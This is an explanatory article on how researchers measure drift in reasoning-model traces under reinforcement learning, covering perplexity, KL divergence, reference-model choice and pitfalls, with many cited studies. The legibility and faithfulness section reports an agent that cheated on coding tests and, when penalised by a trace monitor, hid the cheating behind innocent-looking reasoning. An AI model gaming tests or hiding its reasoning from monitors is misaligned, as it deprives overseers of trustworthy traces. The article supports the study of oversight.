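# Measuring how far AI reasoning text has moved from a frozen reference model

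## Reasoning traces, reference models and the basic quantities

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. Over a long training run, the language of the traces can also change. Familiar words take on odd uses, and some models switch between English and Chinese. Researchers measure the change with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model with frozen weights, by computing how probable the new traces are under the reference model.

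The distance from the reference model matters mostly because people who oversee AI systems read traces to catch misbehaviour, and a trace that nobody can follow is of little use for that. Whether a large distance means the trace is unreadable depends a good deal on which reference model is used.

### How developers make a reasoning model

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of mostly human text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example texts, here problems with a full trace and an answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, and an automatic check of the final answer decides the reward. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)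 but replaced RLHF's learned model of human preferences, which scores the output, with a verification function.

Real pipelines have more steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open one. It starts with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on another 100 billion aimed at skills such as maths and code, and a stage for long documents. Then come SFT, a round of preference tuning, and RLVR.

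Some developers skip SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, rewarding only correct answers and the right layout of reasoning and answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

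### Why the reward leaves the wording free

Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the correct answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, take the simplest case, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of a model $\pi$ on a prompt is then just its probability of reaching $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

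The sum runs over every trace the model could write. A trace in plain English and a trace in private shorthand contribute equally to it if they are equally likely and lead to $y$ equally often. In SFT, however, the loss is $-\ln \pi(z,y\mid x)$, where $z$ is the trace in the training example, so every word of $z$ affects the loss.

Training still changes the wording indirectly. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, draws 16 outputs for each question and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage scales the update for the whole output, so an odd word in the middle of a successful solution gets credit along with the step that solved the problem.

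Sullivan and Koller prove that under RLVR a model can drift arbitrarily far from human language without its expected reward ever falling, while under SFT the drift has a finite limit. These results concern what training permits. The finite limit could be very large, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that because models learn from human text first, the traces most useful for reaching an answer will probably be in human language at the outset, and reinforcement learning will then strengthen those traces. This argument is plausible for the start of training but gives less assurance about where a very long run ends up.

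### Scoring a trace with a frozen model

A language model can score text that it did not write. The reference model takes the prompt and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The researcher records the probability of the trace's first token, appends that token to the prompt even if the reference model gave another token a higher probability, and repeats this for each remaining token. The probability of the whole trace is the product of the recorded probabilities.

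The surprisal of a token $w_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference model $q$:

$$s_t=-\ln q(w_t\mid x,w_{<t})$$

Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the reference model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

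Cross-entropy is the expected surprisal when the tokens come from the trained model $\pi$ and the reference $q$ scores them. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is what remains of the cross-entropy after subtracting the trained model's own entropy, $H(\pi)$, which is the uncertainty in its own choice. For a single position:

$$H(\pi,q)=-\sum_w \pi(w)\ln q(w)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_w \pi(w)\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{q(w)}=H(\pi,q)-H(\pi)$$

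Take a trace of only two tokens, "so" and "12", with these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Reference probability | Surprisal (nats) | Trained model's probability | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.470 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Mean | | 1.040 | | 0.582 |

The perplexity of the trace is $e^{1.040}$, or 2.83. The last column holds $\ln(\pi/q)$ for each token, and its mean estimates the KL divergence per token from one sample. The estimate is rough because the true value is an average over everything the trained model might have written. Suppose that only two tokens can follow "so", "12" and "the". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the trained model gives them 0.5 each. The KL divergence at that position is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × (−0.405), or 0.144 nats. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives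 0.131. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ grows when the trained model writes things that the reference would rarely write. Sullivan and Koller put human language first and the model second, so their quantity grows when the model becomes unlikely to produce ordinary human text.

Perplexity and KL divergence can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the trained model in the example always writes "the". Its perplexity under the reference is now 1.33, compared with an average of 1.75 for the reference's own output at that position. The text has become more probable under the reference, but the KL divergence has risen from zero to 0.288 nats because the trained model never writes the alternative, which the reference still gives some probability. Something similar happens in practice. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that models increasingly write text with low perplexity under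 the pretrained model as RLVR continues. A falling perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model has stayed close to the reference.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and scored its traces with a frozen copy of the starting model. The mean negative log-probability was 0.129 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.14. Most tokens in a mathematical derivation are easy to predict from the preceding text, and a trace with a mean this low can still contain a few very improbable words.

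### Which model to measure from

The pretrained model is the earliest reference. A large distance from it means that the traces are unlikely continuations for a model trained mainly on general text. That distance reflects all training since pretraining, including SFT, so it doesn't show by itself how much reinforcement learning contributed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this reference and finds the RL-trained models' responses highly likely under it. *SAGE* (2026) treats high perplexity under the pretrained model as a good sign, evidence of rare lines of reasoning that ordinary training would have suppressed, although it would usually raise concern about garbled text. Its evidence is 64 responses per model on each of two geometry problems, and perplexity doesn't distinguish a rare idea from a badly written one.

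A model described as "pretrained" may also have already been trained on reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included thinking traces in their midtraining data, before any SFT, so their base model presumably assigns lower surprisal to that style than a model trained only on web text would.

Using the SFT model as the reference isolates changes made after SFT. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) computes the average perplexity of ten sampled outputs under this model at each training step and treats changes in that average as shifts in style. A large distance from this reference means that reinforcement learning has moved the traces away from the SFT examples. However, if the developers took those examples from another reasoning model whose language had already drifted, the reference will assign high probability to that drifted language.

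Using an earlier RL checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from partway through the run) as the reference measures only the change since that checkpoint. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL term in the objective and replaced that term's reference with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. If a model drifts slowly, its distance from each new reference can stay small even though it ends far from where it started. The KL divergences between successive references also don't add up to the divergence between the first model and the last.

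When reinforcement learning starts directly from the pretrained model, as with R1-Zero, the pretrained model and the starting model are the same. Researchers often can't use the reference model they would prefer. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, but they point out that Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model, has no public base version, so outsiders have to find a substitute. Sullivan and Koller wanted to measure the distance from human language itself, which nobody can compute, so they used three small instruction-tuned models from different developers as proxies.

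Researchers can also score the same text under different models. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) scores traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under a base model and under ProRL, an RL-trained model. On AIME 2024 questions that only the base model solved, the Sonnet 4 traces have a perplexity of 1.70 under the base model and 2.12 under ProRL. The increase means that ProRL has moved away from Sonnet 4's way of solving those problems, but it doesn't measure how ProRL's own traces read.

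### Earlier work on language drift

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes the same problem in a system that predates reasoning models. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both could already translate when the experiment began, and the first agent's reward depended only on the German. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU (a score for overlap with a human translation), while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. When the reward also included the probability of the English under a separate language model, the English scored between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training text. The paper argues that such a constraint protects syntax but not meaning. RLVR has the same structure, because it rewards the final answer and not the trace that precedes it.

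Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished kinds of language drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their speaker model described a picture so that a listener could pick it out from two. One kind, structural drift, is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measured it as the log probability of the message under a pretrained language model, which is the negative of total surprisal. An ordinary captioning model scored about −8.7. After fine-tuning on the game's reward alone, the score was −442, with messages that kept repeating "camping". With a KL penalty towards the original model, it was −11.75. Part of the gap may be due to message length, since these scores are totals for whole messages rather than per-token averages.

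Semantic drift, in their scheme, is when a message no longer fits the picture, such as "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the message is still fluent and true, but the speaker and listener have given it a further meaning. One experiment isolated this by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. When the speaker and listener trained more of their weights together, the trained listener's success reached 0.96, while that of human listeners fell from 0.92 to 0.88. For example, the message "Mike has a hat" fitted both pictures, but the trained listener still chose correctly because it and the speaker had settled on some further meaning. This drift would not show up in a language model's probabilities for the sentence.

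RLHF arrived at the same measurement from the practical side. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a policy $\pi$ on a learned reward $r$, with the starting language model $\rho$ as an anchor:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is the whole output. The subtracted term is the log-ratio from the table above, summed over tokens, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ziegler and colleagues, who credited the idea to Jaques and co-workers, used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward was valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, often with the SFT model as reference.

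### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model, human or machine, can follow a trace. Jiao and colleagues use predictability, measured by the frozen copy's cross-entropy, as one measure of what they call "junior legibility". But a reader can find every next word likely and still misunderstand the trace. Sullivan and Koller show an example from a small Llama model, trained by RLVR on school arithmetic, whose trace mentions the cost of a dog where the problem concerns the cost of grooming it. The words are ordinary, but a reader who takes them at face value misunderstands the calculation.

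Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Baker and colleagues describe a fully faithful trace as one that captures the model's underlying reasoning and omits no significant part of it. A legible trace can be completely unfaithful if it gives a tidy justification for an answer that the model reached another way. A faithful trace might also be illegible, for example if it records every step of the work in a shorthand unreadable to anyone but the model.

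An overseer needs traces to be both legible and faithful, because a reader learns nothing from an illegible trace and is misled by an unfaithful one. Monitoring improves a lot when traces are even roughly legible and faithful. During the training of a frontier OpenAI model, Baker and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-4o, look for any sign that the agent was passing coding tests without doing the work. They then scored this monitor on cases of two widespread tricks that a simple text search could identify afterwards. The monitor caught 60% of these cases from actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the traces, though its precision fell slightly, from 81% to 77%. In a separate experiment, they included a monitor's verdict on the trace in the agent's reward. Under heavy optimisation, the agent kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking traces that no longer mentioned it. Such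 traces are still legible, and a reference model would probably give them low surprisal too.

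## Perplexity of a trace under the reference model

Perplexity under a frozen reference model is the easiest way to compare a reasoning model's traces with its starting point. It requires only the text of the traces and one pass of the reference model over each, without the trained model's weights or probabilities. However, perplexity depends on both how far the trained model has moved and how varied its writing is, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually changes both.

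### From prompts to a score

The researcher uses the same set of prompts for every checkpoint. Each checkpoint writes several traces per prompt, because one trace is a noisy sample of what the model might write. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, by Nguyen, La and colleagues, used 16 traces per problem. The reference model then scores each trace token by token, as described earlier.

The average should include only the trace tokens. No checkpoint wrote the prompt, so including it would dilute any change. Strictly, the average should also exclude the final answer, although Nguyen and colleagues score the whole response.

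There is more than one way to average. Suppose one trace has 1,000 tokens with a mean surprisal of 0.2 nats, and another has 100 tokens with a mean of 1.5 nats:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Pool all 1,100 tokens, then take the exponential | 1.37 |
| Average the two traces' mean surprisals, then take the exponential | 2.34 |
| Compute each trace's perplexity, then average the two | 2.85 |

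Nguyen and colleagues use the last method, in which a few bad traces can dominate the average. Pooling gives long traces more weight, and trace length changes during training. *DeReason* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning after SFT. In the runs that started from the pretrained model, responses were initially around 1,200 tokens long whatever their reward. Low-scoring responses then shrank to under 500 tokens, while high-scoring ones kept their length or grew. A pooled average would therefore have shifted towards the high-scoring responses even if the wording had stayed the same. Reporting both a pooled and a per-trace figure makes this effect visible.

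### Why perplexity can fall as a model moves away

For any trace $z$, the surprisal under the reference $q$ splits into two parts:

$$-\ln q(z\mid x)=-\ln \pi(z\mid x)+\ln\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}$$

The first part is the trace's surprisal under the trained model $\pi$ that wrote it, and the second is the log-ratio between the two models. Averaged over everything the trained model might write, the first part becomes its entropy and the second becomes its KL divergence from the reference:

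$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[-\ln q(z\mid x)\right]=H(\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The single-position formula from the previous section extends to whole traces. Dividing every term by the average number of tokens per trace gives the per-token version, and the exponential of the per-token cross-entropy is the pooled perplexity. When the reference model scores its own text, the KL term is zero and only the model's entropy remains.

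The table below lists a made-up base model, which has an entropy of 0.9 nats per token, and models that reinforcement learning might produce from it.

| Model | Entropy | KL from base | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.46 |
| After RL | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| After RL, narrower and further away | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| After RL, much further away | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.72 |

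In the second row, perplexity falls from 2.46 to 1.65 although the model has moved away from the base. The third model has twice the KL divergence from the base and the same perplexity. Perplexity rises above the base model's own only when the KL divergence exceeds the entropy the model has lost. A model that has lost 0.6 nats of entropy would need a KL divergence above 0.6 nats.

The loss of entropy can be very large. In *DeReason*, the entropy of a model trained directly from the pretrained base started at about 2.0, dropped steeply over the first 20 steps and settled below 0.10. If those figures are in nats per token, the base model's own text has a perplexity of about 7.4, and the trained model could diverge by about 1.9 nats per token, enough to allow very strange writing, before its traces had a higher perplexity than that text.

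Anyone who has the trained model can separate the two terms by also recording that model's surprisal for each token. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), which modifies GRPO to draw preference signals from the ranking of attempts, reports perplexity under the model that generated the text. This captures only the entropy term. On a question from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, the perplexities of traces from ordinary GRPO fell in a narrower band than those from the modified method. The comparison shows how concentrated each model has become, but it can't measure distance from a frozen reference because it doesn't use one.

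Another solution is to keep a fixed set of traces from the base model and score them under each new checkpoint. The expected surprisal is then the base model's entropy plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. Since the base model's entropy doesn't change, any increase comes from the divergence. This is KL divergence in the other direction, so it rises when the trained model stops writing things the base model would have written.

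### Measurements on mathematics

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known measurement of this kind. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and, for each, sampled 16 responses from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. They then computed the perplexity of every response under the pretrained model. The perplexities of the RL-trained model's responses closely matched the lower part of the range for the pretrained model's own responses, which means the RL-trained model wrote the kind of solution that the pretrained model was already most likely to write.

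Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output. Their perplexity evidence comes from only two problems, and the perplexities alone don't establish this conclusion, because a loss of entropy would lower them too. In a separate test on AMC problems, they measured an output entropy of 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the RL-trained one. With a gap that size, the RL-trained model could diverge from the base model by about a quarter of a nat per token without its traces having higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own traces.

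Their stronger evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has since found a similar result with a smaller Qwen model. It isolated 29 school arithmetic problems that the model got wrong before RL, when it always took its most probable token, but got right after RL. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

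Nguyen and colleagues tracked perplexity while training Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They ran GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. The fall in perplexity mentioned earlier appeared on all four test sets. They also measured the reverse, and the base model's own traces, including those that reached correct answers, became steadily less likely under the checkpoints. The models were therefore moving away from the base while the perplexity of their traces under it fell.

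The narrowing was also visible in performance. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH500 problems rose from 59.7% to 80.4% with a single attempt, but its coverage with 256 attempts fell from 96.0% to 92.8%. One exception was AIME 2024, where the same model's coverage with 1,024 attempts rose from 81.8% to 84.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that in RLVR the model learns only from solutions it samples itself. Suppose it writes one correct solution 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. In groups of eight attempts, the first appears at least once in about 94% of groups and the second in about 8%. Training therefore strengthens the common solution far more often, and the rarer one loses probability as the common one gains it. They checked this in a toy problem with 50 possible actions, two of them correct. When one correct action started out much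 more likely than the other, reinforcement learning concentrated probability on it, while supervised training on both made them equally likely within ten updates.

They recorded a shift from Python code to ordinary prose that any reader would notice. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes use one and sometimes the other to solve problems, but the code largely disappeared as GRPO went on, even on the Minerva problems, where it had been more accurate at the start. The prose is probably easier for an overseer to follow, but perplexity under the base model doesn't distinguish this kind of narrowing from any other.

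These experiments used short runs on mathematics, which pretrained models have seen a lot of. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled setting that RL extends what a model can solve in 128 attempts only when pretraining has barely covered the task and the RL problems are at the edge of the model's competence. Perplexity might behave differently on such tasks, but that experiment did not measure it.

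Text can also become more probable under the base model without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) drew traces from the unchanged Qwen2.5-Math-7B by a method that favours whole solutions with high probability. The method repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the rewrite according to the model's own probabilities. On MATH500, these traces were more likely under the model than its ordinary output, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. GRPO reached 78.5%, and its traces were concentrated at the highest likelihoods. Perplexity should therefore fall even if a model has only become more selective among outputs it could already produce.

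### Has perplexity ever risen?

None of these studies reports a run in which mean perplexity under a frozen pretrained model rose. *SAGE* comes closest. It changes the anchor of the KL penalty so that training favours points where the base model was uncertain how to continue. On the two geometry problems it examined, its variants produced more traces of unusually high perplexity than standard RL did. This doesn't necessarily mean that average perplexity rose, and nothing suggests that the traces were hard to read. In a separate analysis of correct AIME solutions, one variant used proof by contradiction more often than the base model and the GRPO-trained model, which almost never used it. That count relied on a crude search for set phrases such as "assume for contradiction".

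*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained models with rewards for incorrect answers and measured the perplexity of fixed text under checkpoints at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150. Perplexity over the full text rose for Qwen2.5-Math on the MATH-500 test set, and also for Llama and OLMo models. These results show that the models became worse at predicting ordinary problem text, but they don't show how well the original model would predict the trained models' own traces.

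The clearest rise in perplexity comes from outside reasoning models. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, training on the game's reward alone made the speaker's messages far less probable under a pretrained language model. By the identity above, the same can happen in RLVR when divergence grows by more than entropy falls. R1-Zero would be an obvious model to test because its traces mix languages and because we can infer little from 500 steps of GRPO about a run twenty times as long.

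### Repetition makes odd words cheap

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of the trace. Words that have appeared recently in human text are likely to appear again, so a pretrained model raises their probability. After a strange habit has appeared a few times in a trace, the reference model therefore assigns it a higher probability, and further repetitions do little to raise the perplexity.

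Suppose a model has begun to write "lantern" where a person would write "check", and uses the word 40 times in a trace of 1,000 tokens. The reference model might give the first "lantern" a surprisal of 11.5 nats, the next two 5 and 3 nats, and the other 37 about 1 nat each. These total 56.5 nats and add less than 0.06 nats to the trace's mean surprisal. If every use had a surprisal of 11.5 nats, the word would add 0.46. A human reader can also learn a new word from repeated use, but working out what "lantern" means is much harder than predicting that it will appear.

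Loops are worse, because they can make a bad trace score better than a good one. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of ordinary reasoning at 0.5 nats each, then repeats one sentence for another 500 tokens at 0.02 nats each. The loop lowers the trace's perplexity from 1.65 to 1.30. How far it falls depends on the reference model and on what is repeated. The repetitive messages in the picture game, for example, still scored very badly.

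One control is to average surprisal separately over the first occurrence of each word in a trace, where earlier repetition lowers it least. Another is to score each passage given only the prompt and a short stretch of preceding text. This also raises the surprisal of ordinary reasoning, because earlier results are no longer in the reference model's context, so the researcher has to score the base model's traces the same way. For loops, it is usually enough to report how much of each trace repeats earlier text and to look at the traces where that share is high.

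### Rare spikes disappear in the mean

A few very strange words barely change the average over a long trace. The RL-trained model of Jiao and colleagues had a mean surprisal of 0.129 nats per token. If 5 tokens in a 1,000-token trace with that mean instead had a surprisal of 12 nats each, the mean would rise to 0.188 and the perplexity would rise from 1.14 to 1.21. Yet five unintelligible words at key steps could make the argument impossible to follow.

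Averaging over tokens can also hide changes in style. In an example from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a pretrained Qwen3-8B model begins its solution to a geometry problem with "To solve this problem". After RL, the solution begins "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me". A person notices this at once, but even if the new opening added 15 nats, it would raise the average for a 600-token trace by only 0.025 nats per token.

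The changes that matter most for performance may also be sparse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that the improvement from RL comes mainly from the few positions where the two models' most probable tokens differ. Mean surprisal can hide sparse changes, so it helps to also report the 99th percentile, the maximum, and the share of tokens above a high threshold such as 10 nats. A list of the tokens above that threshold, shown in context, is often more informative than any of these figures.

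### Temperature, templates, tokenizers and difficulty

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likelier tokens. At a temperature of 1, it samples from its probabilities as they stand, and below 1 it picks the likely tokens more often. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a tiny example that shows how much this can matter. A model writes answers of two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. It starts with *a* 60% of the time. After *a*, it writes another *a* 90% of the time, and after *b* it is undecided. The paper compares a temperature of one half with squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them to sum to 1. The perplexities in the last column follow from its numbers, with the original model doing the scoring:

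| How the same model writes its answers | Share starting with *b* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.400 | 1.77 |
| Temperature ½ | 0.308 | 1.60 |
| Squared whole-answer probabilities | 0.213 | 1.53 |

All three rows use the same weights. A researcher who sampled the base model at temperature 1 and the trained model at 0.6 would find a drop in perplexity even if training had changed nothing. Many evaluations also cut off the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues generally sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it removes the rare words needed to study language drift. Sampling every model at temperature 1 with no cut-off controls for both effects. It is also useful to raise the trained model's temperature until its entropy matches the base model's, as Yue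 and colleagues did for pass@k. Any remaining difference in perplexity then comes from divergence.

The prompt template, the fixed text and formatting around each problem, affects both models. Yue and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt as the RL-trained one, without worked examples, and observed that base models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses in this setting. If a base model writes incoherently because the template is unfamiliar, its own text will have high perplexity, and the trained model's text will seem to have low perplexity by comparison. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement with a second template and with a few worked examples in the prompt. They should also leave out the markers that open and close the reasoning, because a pretrained model may never have seen them.

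Tokenizers split text differently, so perplexities per token from two unrelated reference models aren't comparable. Suppose two models both give a 100-character sentence a total surprisal of 30 nats. One splits it into 20 tokens and has a perplexity of 4.48, while the other splits it into 25 and has a perplexity of 3.32. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes gives both models the same value, in this case 0.30 nats (0.43 bits) per character. If the trained model and the reference share a tokenizer, scoring the exact tokens that the trained model sampled is safest, since converting them to text and back can produce a different split.

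The subject and difficulty of a problem can affect a trace's perplexity more than anything else does. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports perplexities for Qwen2.5-7B that range from 2.56 on mathematics, through about 16 on common-sense questions and 18 on medical ones, to 41.35 on the PharmDB set. A change in the mix of problems between two checkpoints could easily affect average perplexity more than training does. Researchers should therefore compare models problem by problem and average the differences. Restricting the comparison to correct traces can make the mix differ again, because a better model solves harder problems, whose traces then enter its average.

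The problems should also be ones the model didn't train on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, a related algorithm, and found that traces for the same prompt became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning. It explores using this convergence to detect whether a problem was in the training set. If the effect is stronger on training problems, as detection requires, perplexity will fall further on them than on new ones.

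### The perplexity of the answer given the trace

Some training methods use a quantity that sounds almost the same, which is how probable the correct answer becomes once the model has read the trace. For a trace $z$ of $T$ tokens and an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, the two mean surprisals are:

$$\text{trace: } -\frac{1}{T}\ln q(z\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{answer given trace: } -\frac{1}{N}\ln q(y\mid x,z)$$

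The second measure scores only the answer, with the trace given as context. A good score doesn't show that the language of the trace is probable under the reference model, because private shorthand can be very improbable and still make the right answer almost certain. Fluent remarks about the importance of careful thinking can also be highly probable and leave the answer as uncertain as before.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of a reference response as a reward for tasks such as creative writing, where no automatic check exists. For each prompt, it computes the reference response's log-probability after the model's trace and the model's own response. The reward is the share of other attempts at the same prompt that make the reference response less probable. A second reward counts the reasoning steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and also raise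 the reference response's probability. Apart from that list of reflective words, neither reward depends on how the trace is worded.

Jiang and colleagues also use ordinary perplexity earlier, when they prepare traces for SFT. A model proposes several continuations after each reflective word, and they keep the one that gives the whole text the lowest perplexity. This step selects for predictable language, but the later RL reward doesn't.

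Answer perplexity and full-text perplexity can move in opposite directions during a single run. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, the perplexity of the correct answers fell for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 while full-text perplexity rose. The paper attributes this to memorisation, since those problems were probably in the model's pretraining data. Answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, a newer set that the paper treats as uncontaminated.

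## Token-level KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

A researcher who can run both models can measure divergence directly by comparing their next-token probabilities at each position of a trace. This avoids the entropy term that complicates perplexity and shows where in the trace the models differ. In the runs researchers have analysed so far, RLVR barely changed the probabilities at most positions but changed them a lot at a small share of positions.

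### Splitting a trace into positions

Because a trace's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, the log-ratio between the two models for a whole trace is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging that sum over traces written by the trained model $\pi$ gives the KL divergence over whole traces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,w_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,w_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

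The term in brackets is the divergence at one position, given the trace up to that point (the prefix). The average is over prefixes that the trained model writes.

Suppose every trace has two tokens. The trained model begins with "so" 90% of the time and "let" 10% of the time, while the reference $q$ begins with "so" 60% of the time and "let" 40% of the time. The divergence at the first position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226 nats. After "so" the two models agree, and the divergence is zero. After "let" the trained model always writes "n", which the reference writes only a quarter of the time, so the divergence there is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The trained model reaches that point in 10% of its traces, so the total is 0.226 + 0.1 × 1.386, or 0.365 nats. Computing the divergence from the probabilities of complete traces gives the same number.

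Total divergence grows with the length of a trace. If training doubles the length of a model's traces, their total divergence can double even if the average per token stays the same, so it helps to report both.

The prefixes also affect the result, for the same reason that repeated odd words add little to perplexity. If the trained model opens a trace in an unusual style, later positions may show little divergence because the reference is conditioned on the same opening, even though it would almost never have started that way.

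### What each direction penalises

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ weights each log-ratio by the trained model's probabilities, so it penalises the trained model for writing what the reference would not. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ weights by the reference's probabilities, so it penalises the trained model for dropping what the reference would write. The table gives both divergences for a single position, where the model writes either a particular word or something else. The first row is the "so" example.

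| Change at one position | Reference probability of the word | Trained model's probability | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours a common word more | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| Takes up a very odd word | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1.056 | 0.105 |
| Drops a familiar word | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.105 | 1.056 |

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ is therefore the better choice for detecting strange vocabulary, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ is more sensitive to narrowing. Measuring $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ over whole traces requires traces written by the reference model. If it is computed along the trained model's traces instead, the comparison at each position is still valid, but the sum is not a divergence between the two models' whole outputs.

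Many papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse". *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that the names refer to optimising one distribution while the other stays fixed. With a frozen reference, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward divergence and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ the reverse. Ordinary training on text minimises the forward divergence, with the training text in place of $q$. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the text, so the model must spread its probability widely.

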